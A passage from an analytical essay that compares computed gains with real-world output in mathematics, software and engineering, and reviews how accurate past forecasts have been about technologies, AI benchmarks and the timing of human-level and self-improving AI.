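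More than half of the October results have no formal proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. One of the most prominent results, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, was still unchecked in late November. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times, in an interview relayed by 72news.ru (2026), that the result had simplified his work but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

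Computers have also made checking proofs far faster. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 of the best way to stack spheres, and his team took from 2003 to 2014 to produce a version that a machine could verify. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. He had found the proof with Claude, and it ran to about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified it the next day, after running several independent checkers on it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

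AI has brought some trustworthy mathematical proofs forward by years and perhaps by decades, which is the strongest example of a speedup in any of these fields. The gain so far is smaller for results that other people can use. James Maynard, a leading number theorist, notes in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands the Riemann proof. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expects uses to follow if mathematicians absorb the ideas, or if people let AI do the understanding and applying as well.

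The physics results are more disputed. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe most of the known forces, rests on sound mathematics. By 10 November, five physicists whom OpenAI had asked to assess the proof were satisfied, mainly because they had checked that the Lean code matched the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page manuscript. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, calls the proof an important milestone but thinks it unlikely to change how physicists work. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, is much harsher in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. He denies that the result solves half of the prize problem. He also objects to another section of the manuscript, which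 OpenAI presented as completing the standard theory of particles, because it leaves out the Higgs field, an essential part of that theory.

### Software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, using records of which AI tools each one used. They compared developers who took up a tool with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved changes to a program) by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work in conversation with the programmer brought the total increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent.

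Releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use, rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. They attribute the difference to the human steps between writing code and publishing it, and estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which makes the two strong complements.

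With an elasticity that low, faster coding can help only a little. Suppose the weak-link formula has two tasks, writing code and everything else. If 2.8 times as much code produces 1.3 times as many releases, the formula implies that releases can't exceed 1.33 times their original number, however much code the AI writes. Further gains would have to come from reviewing, testing and deciding what to build. An AI that took over those tasks too would change the elasticity, so this limit applies to the tools of early 2026.

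Other measurements also show increases, but of different sizes. LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) reports 741 per cent more code and 20 per cent more releases. Agents write long programs, so the amount of code can grow much faster than the number of commits. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which examined over 30 million commits by 160,000 developers, estimates that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States but raised developers' output by only 3.6 per cent. The 3.6 per cent is an average over all developers, including those who hardly use AI, while Demirer and colleagues measured those who had adopted it.

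### The pattern and the choice of cases

| Field | Computed step | Finished product |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 60 times as many simulations, a quarter to a seventh of the wings tested | 7.4 years from launch to delivery, against 4.1 |
| Drugs | A candidate in about 18 months | Still in trials after five years |
| Materials | 380,000 predicted crystals | No reliable measurement |
| Mathematics | About three hours a result | Hundreds of claimed proofs, 42 per cent machine-checked |
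| Software | 180 per cent more commits | 30 per cent more releases, no more use |

In every field except mathematics, users have gained less than the gain in the step done by computer. The difference is smallest where a computer can also check the results. The weak-link models predict this pattern, and it also fits the long history of chip design, where research teams kept growing as layout was automated. The cases therefore support a modest version of the fourth step in the argument. Computation improves work in other fields, but a hundredfold gain in one step has not brought anything close to a hundredfold gain in products.

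These cases are much weaker evidence about what would have happened otherwise. We can't compare the 787 with one designed without simulation, or the drug industry of the 1990s with one that lacked fast sequencing. If each new aircraft and drug is harder to develop than the last, computers may have contributed a lot even where the pace of development stayed constant. Only the software study has a comparison group, but its developers chose for themselves whether to use AI.

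Timing biases the evidence in both directions. If AI halved the length of a twelve-year drug project, a drug begun in 2021 would reach patients in 2027, so its absence from pharmacies in 2026 is almost no evidence against such a speedup. But the first AI-designed drugs to report results are bound to be the quick ones. Companies also publicise their successes. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, and Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect that the model chose some of its own questions.

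The choice of fields matters just as much. Drugs and aircraft are famous examples partly because their slow progress is surprising, and other fields could give a different picture. In weather forecasting, the computer's output is the finished product. Peter Bauer and colleagues reported in 2015 that forecasts had gained about one day of useful range per decade, so that a six-day forecast was as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. Computation clearly drove much of that gain, together with better satellites, but each extra day came with a roughly thousandfold increase in the speed of the fastest supercomputers.

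## Have technologies arrived sooner or later than predicted?

Records of aircraft, drugs and materials don't show when these products would have arrived without computers. Old forecasts partly make up for this, because they record when informed people expected a technology to arrive. Computing grew exponentially throughout the period these forecasts cover. If that growth sped up other engineering while forecasters assumed it would continue at its old pace, most technologies should have arrived before their predicted dates.

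### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. About 45 per cent of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

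Experts judged about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communications in *The Year 2000* to be accurate, compared with less than about half in every other field. They gave their highest ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. They gave their lowest to those of human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap defence against ballistic missiles (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*).

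Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because its costs had been falling and its capabilities rising for years before 1967. Kahn and Wiener could extend those trends, which then continued, but they had no such trend to extend for hibernation.

This way of scoring can show that a technology came late but not that it came early, because an innovation that appeared in 1970 counts as accurate, just like one that appeared in 1999. The failed predictions are all for technologies that had not arrived by 2000, so the low scores outside computing mean that physical technologies came late or not at all.

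Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser considers several readings of this remark and concludes that they were hugely overconfident, since fewer than half of the innovations arrived in time.

In air travel, however, forecasters who extended the old pace would have named dates that were too early rather than too late. Airliner speeds roughly tripled in the three decades before 1967, as jets replaced propellers. Letters from Prometheus points out that the fastest common form of passenger transport has hardly become faster since. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976, but it retired in 2003 without a successor.

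### Forecasts that name a year

To measure early arrivals, researchers need forecasts that name a year, and they need a rule for how close a forecast must be to count as successful. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30 per cent of the forecast's length, on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event came between 1997 and 2003. A thirty-year forecast would be allowed nine years on either side.

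Even with this allowance, only 14 per cent of forecasts for 11 or more years ahead succeeded, compared with 38 to 39 per cent of shorter ones. Fye and colleagues found that events were as likely to happen before the predicted date as after it. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than those about other technologies, but the data did not show why. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while methods based on numerical trends were best at predicting when.

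Carie Mullins, one of the four researchers, later led a larger study for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) covers forecasts for at least ten years ahead, about technology and other subjects, including population and the economy. Her team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 reports and could check 435 of them. Of the 128 checked forecasts about technology, 37 per cent came true within the 30 per cent allowance. This time the length of the forecast made little difference to its accuracy.

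The higher success rate may come partly from the choice of reports. Open Philanthropy picked them for analytical rigour, and one of the best performers, a NASA space forecast, used numerical trends. Forecasts based on such trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for those based on expert opinion. But all the expert forecasts in that comparison came from a single 1964 report by the research institute RAND, so the gap may reflect that report's subjects as much as its method.

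Mullins also found that events were equally likely to come earlier or later than predicted. This is the best evidence against a general tendency to predict technologies too soon, but it leaves out predicted events that had not happened, because they have no date to compare with the prediction.

The equal split in both studies probably understates how often technologies arrive late. For example, suppose ten forecasts made in 1980 all name the year 2000. Three of the technologies arrive in 1995, three arrive in 2005, and four still don't exist in 2018. The six known errors average zero, but if the other four count as 18 years late, the minimum possible, the average for all ten is about seven years late.

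### Military technology

The most favourable results come from forecasts of weapons and equipment. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed 81 statements about warfare in 2020 or, in a few cases, 2025. The statements came from five works of the 1990s, ranging from a think-tank report to a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored each statement from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as available if any country had a fully tested system, or if anyone was selling it or using it even experimentally.

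The average score was 0.76. The 38 statements about information technologies, such as sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, and the 43 about physical ones, such as guns, vehicles and armour, averaged 0.65. Of the statements about information technologies, 36 were at least half true, compared with 30 of those about physical ones. If the two groups were equally easy to forecast, a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times.

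The scores are higher than those of Fye and colleagues partly because the test was easier. A weapon that appeared fifteen years early would count as fully accurate, and one working system anywhere in the world was enough to count. But Kott and Perconti made the test harder by removing the forecasters' qualifications, turning "possible if research succeeds" into "will be available". They also scored the forecasts about two years before 2020, so they may have judged a few technologies too early.

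A high score doesn't always mean that a technology arrived. One of the five authors predicted that electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground vehicles or aircraft, while the novel put one on a flying gunship. If that author was right, it was because progress was slow. Both predictions were in the category of weapons fired at visible targets, which had the lowest average score, 0.50.

### Three novelists and Kurzweil

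Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, wanted a sample of people who had not become famous by being right about the future. He chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and commissioned Arb Research, a small consultancy, to search their non-fiction for predictions. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, gives these results for predictions at least 30 years ahead, leaving out those that were too ambiguous to score:

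| Writer | All predictions | Predictions about what technology could do |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 correct (44%) | 11 of 15 correct (73%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 correct (47%) | 85 of 167 correct (51%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 correct (32%) | 14 of 34 correct (41%) |

Asimov's score of 73 per cent leaves out another eight technology predictions that Arb found ambiguous or nearly right. If all eight count as wrong, his score drops to 48 per cent. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were that something impossible, such as time travel, would not happen. He got only one right out of the 17 predictions that the scorers considered difficult.

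Asimov and Clarke forecast communications best. In 1964 Asimov foresaw that people in 2014 would read documents on telephone screens, and Clarke foresaw people running a business from Bali through satellites. They were worse at forecasting transport and manufacturing. Asimov expected land vehicles to increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground, and in 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983.

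Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb often had to guess the intended year, and its scores are weak evidence of how large the timing errors were. An article in Scientific American on Asimov's forecasts concludes that almost every new technology takes longer to arrive than science-fiction writers imagine.

Kurzweil is a more direct test, because he didn't assume the old pace. He expected exponential growth in computing to speed up other fields and set his dates accordingly. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, organised volunteers on the forum LessWrong to score predictions that Kurzweil had published in 1999. Letters from Prometheus gives the results:

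| Predicted date | Predictions scored | True | False | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% | 9% |

When Kurzweil was wrong, he had mostly expected technologies too soon. Many of his predictions for 2009 that were judged false when first scored had come true by 2020, so he was often right about the direction of change. He did worse over twenty years than over ten, as one would expect if he had assumed too much acceleration, since that error grows with time.

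Even computing fell behind Kurzweil's schedule. In 2005 he expected $1,000 to buy about 10^16 operations a second by 2023, but Letters from Prometheus finds from his own data that the real figure was about a hundred times lower. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, that is a delay of about 13 years.

Kurzweil's forecasts in medicine missed by more. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years life expectancy would rise by more than a year every year, so that a person's remaining years would stop shrinking. Life expectancy in the United States was then rising by about 0.2 years a year, and the rise has not sped up since. He had applied an exponential curve to a quantity that had been growing roughly linearly.

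### Why the scores disagree

Kurzweil's supporters have claimed that 86 per cent of 147 of his predictions were right or nearly right. A 2022 review checked the Wikipedia list cited for that claim and put the figure at 7 per cent. Such a large gap shows that the percentage depends mostly on how generously the reviewer reads the predictions. Armstrong's figures deserve more weight than either, because he used several volunteers who had no stake in the result.

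The 2022 review took its futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones, and none of those it could score got more than 10 per cent of their predictions right. It found better forecasters among people with deep knowledge of one industry, such as Microsoft's early leaders. But the reviewer picked these people from memory, and people tend to remember forecasters who turned out to be right.

Much of a scorer's freedom to decide whether a forecast came true comes from vague wording. In Mullins's example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, because someone had built one, but a forecast that they would be common by then did not. Her team had to do at least a moderate amount of interpretation for about two-fifths of the forecasts it checked. One forecast in the RAND report was that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984. The bazooka had existed since 1942, so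 her team assumed that the forecasters must have meant something else.

Scorers also see only published forecasts. Editors and readers prefer ambitious ideas to small improvements, which probably fills the lists with technologies that arrive late. Technologies that nobody predicted create the opposite bias, because they arrived earlier than anyone expected but don't appear on any list. Kott and Perconti call this omission perhaps the most profound limitation of their own work, and it applies to every other study here.

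A large forecasting study for the US Army in the early 1990s missed the coming growth in the number of personal computers on the internet. Gene editing with CRISPR could hardly have been on a list of predictions from 1990, because it uses a bacterial defence system that biologists didn't yet understand. Counting such surprises would raise the number of early arrivals, but nobody knows how many to count.

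Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds that earlier studies of long-range forecasts share many limitations. Open Philanthropy also found it difficult to learn much from the study it commissioned from Mullins. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the difference between computing and other fields, which three research teams found using different lists and rules.

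### Six technologies and their dates

Individual cases can show why a predicted date was wrong. But these six are well known partly because their dates were so far off, so they can't be used to estimate how common such errors are.

| Technology | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | 1955: controlled fusion within two decades | No power plant by 2026 |
| Flying cars | 2018: commercial air taxis by 2023 | Uber sold the project in 2020 |
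| Molecular nanotechnology | 2001: self-replicating machines in 25 years | None by 2026 |
| Driverless cars | 2012: rides for ordinary people within five years | First public service in 2020 |
| Human genome | 1990: sequence complete by 2005 | Declared complete in 2003 |
| Solar power | 2009: 244 gigawatts by 2030 | Reached in 2016 |

**Fusion.** The physicist Homi Bhabha made the 1955 forecast as president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy. In December 2022 an American laboratory produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, the first time such an experiment had released more energy than the light delivered. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. Clarke was also too optimistic. In 1960 he imagined fusion-powered factories extracting metals from the sea, perhaps before the end of the century.

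The largest fusion project is ITER, an international reactor in France. When its members signed their agreement in 2006, they planned to start it up in 2016. Its 2024 schedule puts the start of research in 2034 and full operation with fusion fuel in 2039. Faulty welding surfaces and cracked cooling pipes caused some of the delay, and faster simulation doesn't help repair those. In January 2026 the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems said it had installed the first of 18 large magnets in its test reactor, which it planned to start in 2027.

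In 1976, American planners published different dates for a working reactor under different budgets. Actual spending fell below the lowest budget at which they expected one, so the missed dates don't prove that they misjudged the engineering.

**Flying cars.** The American engineer Moulton Taylor flew a car with detachable wings in 1949, and regulators approved it in 1956, but he built only a handful. Building a flying car has been less of an obstacle than the owner's need for a pilot's licence, somewhere to land, and neighbours who will put up with the noise. Uber hoped to avoid some of these problems by using small electric aircraft with professional pilots, but it sold its air-taxi division to the aircraft maker Joby in December 2020, before any such service had begun.

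**Molecular nanotechnology.** A Nobel laureate expected self-replicating nanoengineered machines to take a hundred years. Kurzweil offered this as an example of a date set too late and replied that they would take 25. If the 25 years are counted from his 2001 essay, they ended in 2026. Chemists have made molecular motors and folded DNA into chosen shapes, but nobody has built the kind of machine Drexler described, which could assemble a wide range of products, including copies of itself. So far the laureate's estimate has held up better than Kurzweil's.

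**Driverless cars.** In September 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to ride in self-driving cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, about three years late. The delay was 60 per cent of the forecast's length, so the forecast would fail the 30 per cent rule. Elon Musk's 2019 forecast of a million robotaxis in 2020 missed by much more.

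In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, though its cars still numbered only in the thousands. A scorer would therefore mark the prediction "driverless taxis exist" as true and "most taxis are driverless" as false. Of the four late technologies, driverless taxis depend most on computing and were the least late.

**The human genome.** The American government began the Human Genome Project in 1990 and planned to finish in 15 years. Scientists declared the sequence complete in April 2003, two years early, but about 8 per cent was missing until other researchers filled the gaps in 2022. Under the 30 per cent rule, the 2003 date counts as on time.

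Computing did much to help the Human Genome Project finish early. Sequencing machines read DNA in short pieces, and programs matched the overlapping ends to put the pieces in order. Automated machines and competition from a private company, Celera, also sped up the work. The medical benefits took longer. Francis Collins, who had led the project, wrote in 2010 that it had not yet directly affected most people's health care. In drug development more generally, treatments have also come late even when the computed step came early.

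**Solar power.** In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar panels, the International Energy Agency forecast growth to 244 gigawatts. The world passed that total 14 years earlier than forecast. In 2011 the American government set a target price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for large solar plants by 2020, and the industry reached it in 2017.

Larger factories, cheaper silicon, better cells and government subsidies explain most of this fall in price, so solar power is good evidence that a physical technology can beat forecasts but weak evidence that computing was the reason. Whether solar power came early or late also depends on the forecast. It came earlier than the agency's cautious 2009 forecast but later than Asimov's optimistic one from 1964. He expected large solar power stations in deserts by 2014, which Scientific American describes as slow to arrive.

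### Did physical technologies come early?

None of these studies finds that physical technologies usually arrived early. We would expect early arrivals if computing had strongly sped up every kind of engineering and forecasters had ignored this. The lists for 2000 and 2020 suggest that physical technologies tended to be late. Both lists count an early arrival as a success, so their lower scores for physical technologies come mainly from things that were late or never came. The studies with dated forecasts find as many early events as late ones, but they leave out the timing of everything that still hasn't happened.

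Computing could have sped up technologies that still arrived later than predicted. The engineer in the earlier example promises a battery in 20 years but overlooks half the work, so the job would take 40. If better computers make the work go 1.25 times as fast, the battery arrives after 32 years, which is 12 years late but 8 years sooner than it would have been without them. The track record shows only the net effect of optimism and any failure to expect acceleration. Over the past six decades, optimism about physical technologies seems to have been the larger error.

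Comparing fields within one list removes some of this problem, because the same people made all the forecasts. Kahn and Wiener were presumably optimistic about everything, yet most of their forecasts about computers came true. If cheap computation had sped up transport, materials and medicine nearly as much as it improved computers, more of their forecasts in those fields should have come true too. But they may have understood computers better than medicine, in which case part of the difference in accuracy comes from their knowledge rather than the pace of progress.

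Some forecasters had also already allowed for acceleration. Kurzweil did so openly, and his dates were mostly too early. The clearest underestimates among the six cases were the official forecasts for solar power, made by an agency that expected recent growth to slow. An old forecast is therefore more likely to be too late if it came from a cautious institution and concerned a product already mass-produced, and more likely to be too early if it came from an enthusiast and concerned a machine nobody has built.

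## Have forecasts of AI itself been too early or too late?

A design explosion would begin with AI that improves AI, so its date depends on when such AI arrives. People have been predicting when this AI, or machines with general human abilities, will arrive since the 1950s. Computing as a whole has been the easiest field to forecast, but early forecasts of AI did as badly as those of flying cars.

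### Early dates for thinking machines

In a talk published in 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Thirty-nine years later, in 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov. Chess programs kept improving in between, but Simon and Newell had underestimated how much improvement was needed. At the fifty Elo points a year that Grace found, ten years of progress would take a program from the level of a strong club player, at 2,000 points, to that of a grandmaster, at 2,500, but the programs of 1958 could barely play at all.

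Good's first date for an ultraintelligent machine, 1978, passed without one. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did. The thirty years Vinge allowed ended in 2023, but his forecast could still prove correct because his wider range, 2005 to 2030, has four years left.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. In more than a third, the date was 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and non-experts chose similar dates, and the predictions that had already failed were similar to those whose dates had not yet passed. If forecasters always put human-level AI about twenty years away, their forecasts are nearly useless for planning.

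### Milestones that came early

Recent forecasts of narrower, measurable achievements have instead been too late. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of scores on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved 6.9 per cent of them. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022 and 52 per cent by June 2025. Google's model Minerva reached 50.3 per cent in June 2022, almost three years earlier than forecast.

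A larger test began in 2022, when 169 people took part in a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what then happened:

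| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These are closer to one mistake than to four, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have been wrong on all four. But both groups did underestimate language models, and the superforecasters did so more severely.

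Participants in the same tournament underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but were too optimistic about industrial equipment. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, and the errors in forecasting benchmark scores have continued. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 per cent of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes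 that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had solved only one each but three different ones between them. The jump in ability was therefore smaller than the jump in the percentage score.

Progress in mathematics was a bigger surprise. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward. One of the seven is the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof that Alpöge found with Claude appeared in 2026, about a year after the report. That doesn't refute the forecast, but few of the experts can have expected a solution so soon.

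Enthusiasts' forecasts about the same problems were too early. *2025 in AI predictions*, a scored list, includes a forecast that gave a 60 per cent chance to one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models solving a Millennium problem during 2025, but none did. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which the list rates as mostly false.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

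People who already expected rapid progress predicted benchmark scores well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines 421 forecasts for the end of 2025 made around the start of that year. Half of the forecasters thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
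| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The overestimate for SWE-bench may be due to a faulty test. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4 per cent of those 138, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. A programmer who solved all 500 correctly might therefore have scored only 84 per cent.

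Predicting next year's benchmark scores well doesn't make a forecaster's date for human-level AI more credible. Forecasters who expected machines to do every task by 2030 predicted the scores about as well as those who expected it later. Two people can agree on next year's scores and still put human-level AI decades apart, because they disagree about how much the scores matter.

Companies paid almost twice as much for AI as even these optimists expected, so revenue doesn't fit a simple pattern of AI impressing people in tests and disappointing them in practice. An older set of forecasts came closer to that pattern. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions from Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers. The volunteers had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of compute and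 the number of publications. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, but that error was small enough that it could have been chance.

### What AI researchers expect

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project whose surveys Katja Grace has led since 2016. It asks researchers when there will be a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence, which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The fourth round took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the medians:

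| Survey | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The expected wait shrank by 27 years in eight years, whereas the date that Armstrong and Sotala described kept receding. A well-informed group should revise its dates later about as often as earlier, so three revisions, all to earlier dates, suggest that the previous rounds gave too little weight to the progress already under way. But different people answered each time, and nobody can yet say that 2061 was too late. The latest expected wait, 18 years, also falls within the range common to many failed predictions.

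The wording of the question has affected forecasts more than eight years of news. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to fully automate every occupation, and the median answer in the 2024 survey was 2098, 56 years later than the median for every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and AI Impacts doesn't know why they differ so much. The forecast for occupations has also moved earlier quickly, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024.

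Only about 10 per cent of the researchers invited to the 2024 round replied. Staff at the leading AI companies, who tend to expect faster change, were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026).

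The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave later dates for what looks like an easier target. In April and May 2026 the institute asked about AI that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These forecasts assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and the median expert gives that an 80 per cent chance. Without that assumption, the experts' probability passes 50 per cent when their conditional probability passes 62.5 per cent. They put the conditional probability at 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, so that happens in the late 2050s.

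The panel's shorter-term forecasts again look too slow. Its experts expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had already reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

None of these questions is directly about self-improvement, but the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about it in an October 2026 poll, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). About 26 per cent thought that AI able to improve itself with little human help already existed, 21 per cent expected it within two years, and 35 per cent in three to 25 years. The sample is small, but the spread suggests that researchers don't agree on what would count as self-improving AI.

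### Grading AI 2027

Unlike most forecasts of self-improving AI, *AI 2027* made enough dated predictions for people to check its pace along the way. In 2021 its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, described what he expected over the next five years, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges most of it right. AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he predicted, and the flood of AI propaganda he expected did not appear.

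In the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI takes over all programming at an AI company around the start of 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put measurable progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. AI's contribution to the speed of AI research, which matters most for the argument, was well behind schedule. By August the AI Futures Project had raised its overall estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. The scenario's largest error was about public attention to AI, which had grown much less than predicted.

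The grade implies a new date for the full automation of programming. The scenario put it at the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, 21 months of progress take 28 months, so the new date would be around August 2027. At 60 per cent they take 35 months, so it would be early 2028. This calculation holds only if everything moves at the same pace, and the grades show revenue and research moving at very different speeds.

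Kokotajlo and his co-authors moved their forecasts later during 2025. His median for an "Automated Coder" then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

In August the group added a simple way to calculate the date. Suppose AI makes programmers u times as fast. The method assumes that the gain, u − 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo puts u at 2 today and at 20 for an Automated Coder, and he expects the gain to double every five months. It must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or 21 months, and that gives May 2028. Different inputs change the answer as follows:

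| Speed-up today | Doubling time of the gain | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 10 months | early 2030 |

A large error in the estimate of today's speed-up shifts the forecast by only a year, because exponential growth soon makes up the difference. The doubling time matters more, and the evidence for it comes largely from surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity. The group gets similar dates by extrapolating revenue and METR's task lengths, and finds this somewhat encouraging. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards answers they already believed.

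Since August, the group's forecasts have also assumed that AI companies go as fast as technically feasible. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that companies don't always do so.

### Metaculus dates that stopped moving earlier

In 2020 the median forecast on Metaculus for the first "general AI system" was 2062, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). By March 2023 the forecast date was only about ten years away. It then stopped moving earlier, and in late July 2026 it was October 2032.

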